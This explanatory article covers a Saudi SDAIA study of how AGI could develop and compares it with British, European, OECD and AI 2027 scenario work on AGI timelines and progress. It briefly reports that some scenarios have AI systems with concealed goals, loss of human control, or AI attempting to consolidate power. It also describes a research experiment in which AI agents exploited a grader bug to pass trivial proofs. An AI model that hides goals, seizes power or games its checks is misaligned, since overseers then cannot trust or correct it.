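# The SDAIA study of how artificial general intelligence could develop

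## SDAIA, the Geneva meeting and the meaning of AGI

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) is the government body responsible for data and AI policy in Saudi Arabia. On 8 July 2026 the London-based Arabic daily Asharq Al-Awsat reported, in *دعوة سعودية للشراكة الدولية لسد الفجوات* (2026), on an SDAIA study that sets out scenarios for how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could develop. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at about human level. The headline mentioned the study after a Saudi call for an international partnership to close gaps in AI. The call came from Geneva, where Saudi Arabia was taking part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

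The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025 as a forum where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss rules for AI. The forum has no power to bind any of them. It met in Geneva alongside the AI for Good summit. That month, the United Nations also published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by an expert panel that the Assembly had set up together with the Dialogue.

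Saudi Arabia made its call for a global partnership on AI two days before the study appeared alongside it. Akhbaar24 reported the call from Geneva on 6 July in *المملكة تدعو العالم للشراكة لسد فجوات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). That evening, Almowaten's *السعودية تعزز ريادتها العالمية في حوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) presented the country's part in the Dialogue as strengthening its global leadership in AI governance. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) published the government's English version, *Saudi Arabia Calls for Global Partnership to Bridge AI Gaps* (2026), on 7 July. In it, the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, speaks mainly about how a few countries hold most of the advanced models and data centres. He mentions neither SDAIA nor AGI.

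So the study and the call came from separate bodies, and the newspaper seems to have connected them. Nothing Alswaha said suggests that the partnership is a policy SDAIA derived from its scenarios. *The Future of AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a programme entry from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, does list an SDAIA officer, Aljohara Althenyan, as a panellist in Geneva that week, on the afternoon of 8 July. The organisers described the session as an overview of Saudi strategy, governance, skills and research, and did not mention the AGI study.

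Almost all the coverage from those three days is Saudi. The Saudi Research and Media Group owns both Akhbaar24 and Asharq Al-Awsat. Their reports are reliable enough on what officials announced, but they are not an independent check on those announcements.

### SDAIA and what it publishes

Saudi Arabia established SDAIA in 2019. Its chairman is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also the prime minister, according to InDiplomacy's *Saudi Arabia advances artificial intelligence development*. He already chaired the board when SDAIA organised a global AI summit in Riyadh in 2022, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host Largest Int’l Gathering of AI Policymakers* noted at the time. Arab News' *Saudi AI authority reports Kingdom’s major advancements ahead of global summit* (2024) identified Abdullah bin Sharaf Al-Ghamdi as SDAIA's president, the position below chairman.

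The authority does several jobs that other countries often divide. It leads the national AI strategy and AI governance, and it runs systems that the rest of the state depends on. One of these, according to MCIT, is a platform that connects the data of more than 60 government entities while each keeps its data in its own system. SDAIA also represents the country abroad in technical work on AI risk. According to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*, SDAIA took part for a second year in preparing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

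SDAIA writes policy, runs infrastructure and promotes Saudi AI to the world. Its studies are therefore good evidence of what Saudi officials are thinking about, but much weaker evidence of whether or when AGI will arrive.

Most of SDAIA's many publications are either reviews of AI in the country or surveys of a technology for officials and businesses. *State of AI in Saudi Arabia*, which Al-Ghamdi presented in September 2024, is a national review covering 2019 to 2023. Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA* (2025) describes a survey of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In that survey, SDAIA relayed a figure of $202 billion for spending on the technology by 2028 and said it could reduce operating costs by 30% or more. Another survey covers agentic AI, systems that take actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Highlights Dimensions, Developments,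 Global Landscape of Agentic AI* lists perception, reasoning, learning, action-taking and communication among the six capabilities that SDAIA ascribes to such systems, and mentions a roadmap for adopting them across the economy.

The scenario study belongs to a smaller group of work in foresight, the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. It is easily confused with an earlier SDAIA foresight study on AGI, *Foresight on the Governance of Artificial General Intelligence: Current Landscape and Future Prospects*, which deals with regulation. The earlier study appeared in or after January 2025, since it refers to Stargate, the American data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced that month. According to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Study Discloses Revolution of Artificial General Intelligence*, SDAIA found that national approaches differed and that there were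 no specific frameworks for regulating AGI. Leaders MENA's *SDAIA Study Highlights the Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence* gives the same account in nearly the same order, which suggests that both outlets worked from one press release.

### What counts as AGI

A study of how AGI could develop depends on how it defines AGI. Musser (2026) observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, written for Scientific American, that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since become looser. Three definitions cover most current uses.

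The most common definition of AGI is human-level performance at most intellectual tasks. It goes back at least to 1997, when the physicist Mark Gubrud described systems that would rival the human brain and could be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. According to Al Riyadh Daily, SDAIA's earlier study describes AGI similarly, as AI that people expect to perform tasks similarly to humans. The definition is hard to apply because it doesn't specify whether the human is an average adult or a trained specialist, or whether "most" means just over half of all tasks or nearly all of them. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

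Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, tried to remove that vagueness in *Levels of AGI* (2024). They replaced the single threshold with two scales, one for performance and one for generality. On the scale of generality a system is either narrow, which means built for a defined set of tasks, or general, which means able to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including the task of learning new skills. Performance has five levels above zero:

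| Level | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people |

Under this scheme, a chess program can be superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot of 2023 was general but only "emerging". Morris and her colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what earlier writers had meant by AGI. The scheme lets people debate a system's level instead of whether it is AGI. Someone must still choose the tasks and find skilled adults for the comparison, which is most of the practical difficulty.

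OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defined AGI by economic output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition ties AGI to something a government can observe, and it excludes a system that excels in examinations but cannot finish a job without supervision. However, firms take time to reorganise and the law may reserve some tasks for people, so a capable system could exist for years before its effects were clearly visible in employment or output.

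GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, shows how widely these definitions can differ. After two technology executives said, without defining AGI, that it had arrived, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed the public evidence about Astra against several proposed tests. One was ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores an unfamiliar environment without verbal instructions, works out the goal and plans how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

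Astra is an AGI of some level under the scheme of Morris and her colleagues. They had already classed the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", and they count learning new skills as part of being general, so a near-perfect score at finding one's way in new environments is evidence for a higher rank. The same model does not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. Much of the world's paid work is physical, such as building houses, harvesting crops and lifting patients, and a language model by itself can't do this work, let alone do it better than people. A reader could rescue the claim that Astra is an AGI by inserting "cognitive" before "work", but that would change the definition. Even a single test, ARC-AGI-3, does not settle the question, because Astra has two scores on it. If someone had fixed the pass mark for AGI at 90% in advance, the verdict would have depended on the adapter.

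Superintelligence is AI that clearly outperforms humans, or whole organisations of humans, at nearly all intellectual tasks. A policy paper hosted by METR, a research group that tests advanced models, takes its definition from the top level of the DeepMind scale, a system more capable at intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans. Outperforming organisations is harder. A system might beat every individual chemist and still fall short of a pharmaceutical company, where thousands of specialists divide the work and check each other's results. SDAIA's earlier study used the customary series of artificial narrow intelligence, AGI and artificial superintelligence. The series is convenient, but a real system may not fit any one category, because it may be far above human level in mathematics and still below it in some ordinary task.

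### Scenarios and forecasts

SDAIA's study consists of scenarios, each a coherent account of one way the future could go. Planners use scenarios to think through decisions and don't have to give them probabilities. A forecast, by contrast, is a statement of how likely an outcome is or when it will happen, which people can later score for accuracy.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that some AI system will pass an agreed test by 31 December 2026. After that date, anyone can score the forecast. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster scores 0.09 if a system passed and 0.49 if none did, and lower scores are better. Scores on many such questions distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

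Public statements about AGI are seldom so precise. *Firms and Researchers at Odds over Superhuman AI*, an AFP report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that the milestone "could come as early as 2026". He gave a date but no probability, so he will not have been proved wrong if 2026 ends without AGI, and people who define AGI differently will not agree on whether he was right. The expert opinions collected in SDAIA's earlier study have the same problem. Some put AGI by 2030 and others between 2040 and 2060, a gap that may come partly from real disagreement about the pace of progress and partly from experts meaning different things by AGI.

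*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five possible futures for the technology. They are meant to inform "decisions under deep uncertainty", for which nobody can give trustworthy odds. In one of them, Plateau, as the web version describes it, progress hits technical limits, a shortage of data holds models back, and AI settles into useful but narrow applications. A ministry could use Plateau to check whether its plan for new data centres would still make sense in such a world. This is worth doing even if the ministry thinks a plateau unlikely, because the loss would be large if one came.

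If AI does not level off, Plateau will have described a world that did not come about, but the set of five scenarios will not have been a missed forecast, because it never claimed that a plateau would happen. A reader can still check Plateau's dated detail that by 2026 models would be getting smarter but still fumbling basic reasoning tasks. A set of scenarios can also fail as a whole, either because events resemble none of them or because they are so vague that no decision would change from one to the next. These are the failures for a government to worry about, since it may prepare carefully for every future in the set and still meet one that its planners left out.

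## The scenarios in the SDAIA study

The only available evidence about SDAIA's own scenarios is the headline and summary of Asharq Al-Awsat's article of 8 July 2026. They show that SDAIA produced a study of more than one scenario for the development of AGI. They don't give the study's title or method, or the number and names of the scenarios, so any description of a particular scenario would be guesswork. The summary is entirely about Geneva, where, in the newspaper's words, Saudi Arabia showed its commitment to using its resources and partnerships to support trustworthy, safe and inclusive AI.

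The verb in the headline, *tarsud*, means roughly "observes" or "tracks", so it could describe either a study in which SDAIA wrote its own scenarios or a survey of other people's. If SDAIA wrote them, the scenarios show which futures Saudi officials think are worth planning for, whereas a survey would mostly show which scenarios those officials have been reading.

The July study is probably a new work and not a fresh report of SDAIA's earlier study on the governance of AGI. The earlier study's title is about regulation, while the July headline is about how the technology might develop. Neither Al Riyadh Daily nor Leaders MENA mentioned scenarios when they covered the earlier study. But that study's title includes the words "foresight" and "future prospects", and a press release could easily have left out a chapter of scenarios. The July study could therefore be an expanded edition, though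 the change of subject makes this less likely.

### The earlier study on governing AGI

According to press accounts of the earlier study, SDAIA expected AGI to bring large opportunities in automation, economic growth and scientific discovery, and considered how it could change healthcare and the wider economy. The experts SDAIA drew on thought these gains depended on the right strategies. Al Riyadh Daily reported that the main concern was AGI advancing rapidly without adequate regulation. Because national approaches differed and none was specific to AGI, SDAIA concluded that countries needed to coordinate.

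That conclusion also depends on the premise that AGI developed under one country's rules would affect people in other countries. This is plausible, since companies already sell AI models across borders and a developer could move to wherever the rules were loosest. But coordination could mean anything from sharing test results to signing a treaty with binding limits. Neither press account reports which SDAIA wanted, so a government could agree with the conclusion as reported without committing to anything.

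SDAIA also credited Saudi Arabia with advanced digital infrastructure and described its emerging regulation as aligned with global trends. The claim about regulation is hard to reconcile with the finding that national approaches differ, because a country can't follow all of them at once. SDAIA was judging its own work, so its praise is weak evidence that Saudi policy is good.

SDAIA pointed to the roughly $500 billion Stargate project as a sign of growing global commitment to AGI. Stargate's partners had said they intended to invest that amount, but they had not already set it aside, so Al Riyadh Daily overstated the commitment when it described the money as "allocated for AGI development". Stargate also pays for data centres, which can run today's chatbots as well as train more advanced systems, so the figure is better evidence of how much computing power AI companies expect to need than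 of how close they are to AGI.

The two press accounts differ on the expert predictions that SDAIA collected. Al Riyadh Daily gives the experts' dates as predictions for AGI itself, while Leaders MENA wrote that some expected "progress" by 2030 and others "advancements" between 2040 and 2060. Al Riyadh Daily's version is probably closer to what SDAIA wrote. Some progress by 2030 is almost certain, so experts would have little reason to disagree by decades about when it would occur.

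The earliest and latest of these dates are thirty years apart, which is a good reason to follow a study of governance with a study of scenarios. A ministry that expects AGI by 2030 has to work mostly with the laws, staff and data centres it already has or will soon have, while one that expects it in 2060 has time to train a generation of specialists and see which foreign rules work. Scenarios let officials look for measures that would help in both cases before they know which experts are right. It is unclear whether SDAIA undertook the July study for this reason.

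The later dates already look doubtful for some definitions of AGI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, according to AGI Society. Both men lead companies that benefit from such claims, so their word alone is weak evidence. But GPT-6 Astra's test results make it hard to defend a date of 2040 or later if AGI means human-level performance at intellectual tasks. The later dates are easier to defend under the definition in OpenAI's charter, because it covers economically valuable work as a whole, not only intellectual tasks.

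## How AI scenarios are built, and how SDAIA's compare

SDAIA's method for its July study is unknown, but other organisations have explained theirs. Two of the fullest accounts are the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British officials, and the methodology that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published with its five scenarios. The two teams followed much the same procedure.

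Planners begin by listing everything that might affect how AI develops, from the supply of chips to public opinion. They then pick out the critical uncertainties, the factors that matter greatly to the outcome and that nobody can predict with confidence. Factors that matter but are easy to predict belong in every scenario. Next they give each uncertainty a few possible values, write out every combination and discard those that contradict themselves. They merge or choose among the rest, describe the future each one represents, and name early signs that it is coming about. Specialists call the combining and discarding morphological analysis. Unlike the familiar two-by-two grid, it can handle more than two factors.

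### From 243 combinations to eight

Suppose a ministry settles on five critical uncertainties with three values each:

- AI progress stalls, continues or accelerates.
- Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, is scarce, adequate or plentiful.
- The leading developers are one, few or many.
- The economy's use of AI is low, medium or high.
- Governments are rivals, cooperate a little or have a binding agreement that restricts AI.

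This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. Officials don't have to study each one, because most contradictions lie between two values and they can check the values in pairs. Five factors make ten pairs of factors, each with nine pairs of values, so 90 judgements cover everything. Rejecting a single pair removes up to 27 combinations, since the other three factors can vary in 27 ways. The ministry might proceed like this:

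| Judgement | Pairs rejected | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Progress matches compute: it stalls if compute is scarce, continues if adequate and accelerates if plentiful | 6 | 81 |
| Use matches progress: low if it stalls, medium if it continues, high if it accelerates | 6 | 27 |
| One developer pulls ahead if progress accelerates, and only then | 4 | 15 |
| Scarce compute cannot support many leading developers | 1 | 12 |
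| A binding agreement cannot coexist with accelerating progress or with many leading developers | 2 | 10 |
| If progress stalls, governments neither race nor bother with a binding agreement | 2 | 8 |

Eight combinations are few enough to write up, and the ministry could merge some of them. Of the eight, five have steady progress, two have acceleration and one has a stall.

The first two judgements removed 216 combinations, most of those excluded, and are the easiest to dispute. The first rules out stalled progress with plentiful compute, but roughly this happens in Plateau, one of the futures in CFG's *The future of AI*, where capabilities hit a ceiling despite massive increases in computing power. The second rules out very capable AI in an economy that hardly uses it, which the Government Office for Science accepts could happen if access is restricted or legal and cultural barriers persist.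 A consistency check can remove a real possibility before anyone has described it if a mistaken belief about how the world works is treated as a contradiction.

### How the British and European teams chose

The Government Office for Science first used this procedure in 2023, with more than 70 experts. It took the two extremes of each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other left 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

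For the June 2026 edition, the office worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and technology ministry. It kept the method but rewrote the evidence and all the scenarios. It also separated job losses from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without replacing their staff. The six uncertainties are now capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation, each rated from 1 to 5. These ratings allow 15,625 combinations, so the choice of five scenarios depends heavily on expert judgement.

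CFG worked from August 2024 to April 2025. It started with 25 factors and cut them to nine by dropping those that were mainly causes or consequences of others. It dropped public backlash because backlash acts through other factors, such as the chance of a treaty, and job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The British office made job losses a separate critical uncertainty. Both choices are defensible, because CFG wanted factors that vary independently, while a government has to plan for unemployment even if it is a consequence of another factor.

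Each of CFG's nine factors is a yes-or-no question with a fairly strict definition. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster, and a multilateral safety agreement counts only if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. The team ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the remaining sets into about ten narratives, and revised those with the help of 20 outside experts. It deliberately did not invite anyone directly affiliated with the AI industry.

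CFG published some of its reasons for discarding combinations, so readers can check them. One rule says that, without a multilateral agreement, there can't be both a clear front-runner, meaning a developer at least a year ahead of all others, and an American lead over China of less than a year. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but not if it is Chinese, because the United States would then have no lead. Read literally, the rule removes every future in which a Chinese developer is far ahead and no agreement exists. Another rule excludes a US-Chinese arms race without automated AI research, on the grounds that AI would not become a high enough security priority. This is also doubtful, since governments might race because they expect such automation, well before anyone achieves it.

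CFG also left out worlds where powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are available but not misused on a large scale. It did so to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it thought the harmful worlds were more useful to policymakers, not because it thought the others were unlikely. That is a sensible way to prepare for trouble, but it means the proportion of good to bad outcomes in the set doesn't show how likely each is.

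### The OECD's four speeds

A working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took a simpler approach. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) varied mainly the speed of progress. They reviewed research, interviewed experts, mapped the forces behind recent advances and extended past trends to 2030. The paper does not represent the OECD's official view.

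In the four resulting scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues defined these terms more precisely using nine OECD scales of ability, covering areas such as language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, the scores are the same in 2030. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all of these areas, although robots still largely lag behind human workers unless developers build them for a particular job.

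Since AI may not improve evenly, every scenario has two variants. In one variant of the stall scenario, only problem solving improves, from 2 to 3, and AI becomes a better narrow tool for work such as coding and mathematics. In the other, systems get better at monitoring their own reasoning, which produces simple but usable agents. The two variants of accelerating progress are AGI and superintelligence.

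The OECD set therefore gives a ministry a lot of detail about what AI might be able to do, but much less about who would control it. It treats politics, investment and regulation mainly as things that could speed up or slow down progress. The British and CFG sets cover control more fully, but they make it harder to tell which factor is responsible for a given outcome.

### What happens in the scenarios

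The sets differ most over how little AI might improve. In the OECD's slowest scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Even at the Government Office for Science's lowest capability score, AI is substantially better than in 2026, and systems write nearly all code but struggle with long, open-ended tasks.

Two British scenarios have that lowest score, but their outcomes are very different. In Slow Burn, legal, social and safety constraints limit the use of AI, defences against misuse mostly hold and job losses stay contained. In Open Frontier, open-weight models nearly catch up with the best closed ones. Countries depend less on the United States and prices stay low, but attackers get the same tools as everyone else and generally outpace defenders. For a country that buys most of its AI from abroad, the difference between these two scenarios may matter as much as another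 year or two of technical progress.

CFG makes a similar contrast within Plateau, which has two endings that depend on the result of one huge training run in 2027. In one, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and AI becomes a cheap and widely useful tool. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival releases a comparable open-weight model. By December 2027 a group has broken that model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Planners look for early signs like the result of this run, which is a public event with an approximate date that should change what a government does next.

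In the middle of the range, the Government Office for Science describes two futures in which AI can automate most tasks a person could do remotely. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most of this work, allied countries agree on safety standards and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, firms push people out of most tasks, and the profits largely go overseas. CFG's nearest equivalent is Big AI, where a few companies provide capable agents and gain great power over everyone who depends on them.

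The two British futures in the middle of the range contain AGI by its most common definition, because AI in them matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. Hobbs and colleagues use the term only for a variant of their fastest scenario. This difference is largely one of vocabulary, but a reader who looked only for the word "AGI" could easily conclude that the OECD took it more seriously than the British government did.

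The British set has only one scenario with very fast progress, Take-Off. In it, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, the United States and China race each other, and AI systems have concealed goals that they picked up in training. Because the scenario combines very fast progress, international rivalry and loss of control, officials can't easily tell which of the three caused a policy to fail. The set has no scenario with equally fast progress and reliable systems to compare it with.

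CFG separates these possibilities better, with three fast scenarios. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows development, and one ending leads to a lasting system of licences. Arms Race can end in a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, or in a long stand-off. In Take-off, AI speeds up AI research, and in one ending AI systems try to consolidate power. CFG charts all five of its scenarios by speed of progress and concentration of development, but cautions that the positions are approximate. The chart helps readers compare the scenarios, which CFG produced from the nine yes-or-no questions.

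### AI 2027, a single dated story

AI 2027 is the best-known alternative to this approach. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025 through their organisation, the AI Futures Project. It tells one detailed story, month by month in places, about a fictional American company whose AI agents take over first its programming and then its research. Superintelligence follows by about the end of 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company and the government keep racing China and lose control of their AI, and another in which they slow down and stay in control.

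A dated story forces its authors to explain how each event leads to the next, and readers can compare it with the news. But it is very unlikely to come true as written. If a story needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Readers tend to find a story more believable when it has vivid detail, although the added detail makes it less probable.

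Even when AI 2027 came out, its title did not give the authors' central estimate. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028, and by November 2025 he was giving a date of around 2030. In December the group published a new forecasting model that put the full automation of programming years later than its previous model had. The group then moved its estimates earlier in the spring of 2026, as coding agents improved. These revisions count against the timing of AI 2027 much more than against its central idea that AI could speed up AI research, which might still prove correct later.

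AI 2027 differs less from the other sets of scenarios than it appears to, because many of the same people worked on them. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were among CFG's 20 experts, and CFG used AI 2027's projections to help set upper limits for compute growth. Hobbs and Docherty, who led the OECD work, also advised CFG. The British AI Security Institute helped produce the British government's set, and one of its staff contributed to the OECD's. Because of this overlap, similar futures in several of these publications don't count as separate confirmations.

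Saudi Arabia also had a part in this exchange. Hobbs and colleagues thanked its delegation, among others, for its insights. According to the web page for the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, Hobbs and colleagues' scenarios fed into the International AI Safety Report 2026, which SDAIA helped to prepare. So SDAIA very probably knew of the OECD's four scenarios before July 2026. If its study surveyed other people's scenarios, it may well have included them.

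### SDAIA's work beside the others

The table includes SDAIA's earlier study on governing AGI, as Al Riyadh Daily reported it, because far more is known about it than about the July study.

| Work | Horizon | Main uncertainties | Range of outcomes | Probabilities | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAIA, July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | More than one path for AGI | Not reported | Not reported |
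| SDAIA, earlier study | Expert dates from 2030 to 2060 | When AGI arrives; how countries regulate it | Large gains, or rapid advance without adequate rules | None reported | Probably policymakers |
| Government Office for Science | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Six, each scored from 1 to 5 | AI ahead of people at a minority of cognitive tasks, up to ahead of experts at virtually all | None | British policymakers |
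| Hobbs and colleagues | 2030 | Speed of progress across nine abilities | AI of 2025, up to superintelligence | None | Governments |
| CFG | About 2029 to 2032 | Nine yes-or-no questions | A plateau, up to loss of control | None | Policymakers, especially in Europe |
| AI 2027 | 2027, with endings to about 2030 | One timeline with two endings | Superintelligence, with or without human control | None for the story; separate forecasts of dates | Policymakers and the public |

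SDAIA's earlier study takes AGI itself as its subject and includes expert dates as late as 2060. The British, OECD and CFG sets mostly do neither, and concentrate on the years to about 2030. A longer view is useful for slow decisions, such as where to build power stations. The British outlook to 2040 also looks further ahead, but only in a few paragraphs per scenario. SDAIA also wrote about Saudi Arabia's position, which no British or European team would do in any depth.

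One advantage of the other sets is that outsiders can examine how their makers chose the scenarios. They also cover specific harms, such as automated hacking and mass job losses, whereas press accounts of SDAIA's earlier study mention little beyond a general worry about inadequate regulation. The study itself may discuss specific harms that the press release left out.

Britain's Government Office for Science left any new government action out of its scenarios, so that officials could add a policy and see what difference it made. This would be particularly worth copying, because if SDAIA's scenarios already assume that Saudi policy succeeds, officials cannot use them to test whether it would.

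### Planning without probabilities

None of the three sets of scenarios comes with probabilities. Critics of this practice argue that if no outcome would count against a set, nobody can learn whether its makers understood the subject. They also say that when four futures get equal space, readers may treat them as equally likely even if one is remote.

Scenarios are usually defended as a way to test plans, not as predictions. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the previous edition of the British set, aimed to find a course of action that would work under a range of conditions. Businesses that use scenarios do so for similar reasons, and Snyder's *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (2026) offers a set to executives planning for AI.

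The reply is correct but incomplete, because officials usually need some idea of likelihood before they can act on what they find. Suppose a ministry must choose between a large data centre and a small one. The large one gains $4 billion if AI progress continues and loses $6 billion if it stalls. The small one gains $3 billion or loses $1 billion in the same cases. From the scenarios, the ministry can see that the large centre is dangerous in a stall, but to decide whether to build it, the ministry also needs to estimate the chance of a stall. If *p* is that chance, the large centre has the better expected result when 4 − 10*p* is greater than 3 − 4*p*, or when *p* is below one in six.

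So the ministry only needs to know whether a stall is more or less likely than one in six, and forecasters can help with that even when they disagree about the exact figure. A ministry that could not afford to lose $6 billion might choose the small centre even if a stall were less likely than that. Scenarios and forecasts work best together here, because the ministry can use scenarios to see what is at stake and then use forecasts to decide how much to pay for protection.

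These scenario sets also contain judgements about likelihood, even where they formally avoid them. CFG considered assigning probabilities but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously. Yet one of the main lessons it draws from its scenarios is that futures without disruption are unlikely. The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its work, but it also expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI. That makes Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete at the top, less likely than its equal place among the five scenarios suggests. Rough odds, even with wide ranges, would have made such judgements explicit and let readers score them later.

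Parts of these scenarios can be tested even without odds, because they include dates and numbers. In the OECD's stall scenario, AI in mid-2030 can complete software tasks that take a human expert about four hours, succeeding at least half the time. Hobbs and colleagues got that figure by doubling what systems could do when they wrote, using evidence up to October 2025. But METR's measurements, which the Government Office for Science cites, had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. In software, at least, progress had already passed the level the scenario gives for 2030.

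Plateau is also outdated. In it, progress has largely flattened by late 2026 and models still struggle with basic reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. AI could still stall at a higher level, and a government should still ask what it would do then, but it should assume a ceiling well above the AI of 2025. A ministry that used the slow scenario from either publication unchanged would be planning for weaker AI than already exists.

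## What decides how fast AGI develops

The scenario sets differ most over how fast AI will improve, which depends on where further improvement comes from. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on the step from AGI to superintelligence, describes four routes: more compute and data, new methods, many AI agents working together, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AI companies are already pursuing all four, so these routes also affect when AGI arrives.

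### More compute, new methods and many agents

Compute is the easiest route to forecast, because it has grown fairly steadily for a decade. Genewein and colleagues estimated that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much processing power, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together, these trends increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, where effective compute means computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The researchers rounded this down to tenfold.

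Nobody knows how much AI's ability improves when effective compute grows tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, ability rises steadily, by one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year.

AI's effects could keep growing even if the best systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if spending on compute levelled off, better hardware and algorithms would still make a fixed piece of AI work at least four times cheaper each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A government that planned for a plateau would still have to prepare for almost everyone having AI that only the richest companies can afford now.

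New methods are the hardest route to forecast. Most of today's leading systems start as large neural networks that learn to predict human-made data, and developers then refine them with feedback and practice tasks. According to Genewein and colleagues, there is fairly broad agreement that this method won't reach AGI without additions, such as a way for systems to keep learning after training. Progress will look smooth from outside if developers can add what is missing piece by piece. Otherwise it could stall until somebody finds a different approach, and there is no past trend from which to estimate how long that would take.

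Many agents together might do more than any one of them could, just as people in an organisation gain from working in parallel and specialising. Copies of one AI model can easily work in parallel, but they gain much less from specialising because they all know the same things. A thousand copies can try a thousand ideas at once, but they can't do much to shorten a project in which every step depends on the one before.

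### Seven possible bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues also named seven bottlenecks, and for each they found something that might overcome it.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good human-made training data runs out | Simulations, AI-generated data and practice with automatic feedback |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy stop growing fast enough | Income from AI; more efficient hardware and algorithms |
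| Limits of neural networks | Present methods cannot reach AGI | New methods, perhaps with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Human concepts | Systems trained on human ideas cannot form new ones | Learning from raw data and experiments |
| Evaluation | Nobody can grade superhuman work quickly and reliably | AI that writes tests and helps people grade |
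| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Commercial pressure and rivalry between countries |

Research has become harder in many fields. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training more people takes years, but if AI work becomes four times cheaper each year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers on the same budget in about two years. If AI can do the thinking, the growing difficulty of research therefore slows progress only slightly, though it has a larger effect where researchers have to wait for slow experiments.

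The evaluation problem looks more serious because faster research makes it worse. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures, and an automatic checker graded the proofs. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents reported this and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A company that trained its next model on such scores would reward cheating, and its charts would show progress that had not happened.

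### The feedback model

Recursive self-improvement could outrun these bottlenecks or fizzle out. Economists study the question with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software and E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

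Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = c × A^d, where d = λ − β and c is a constant

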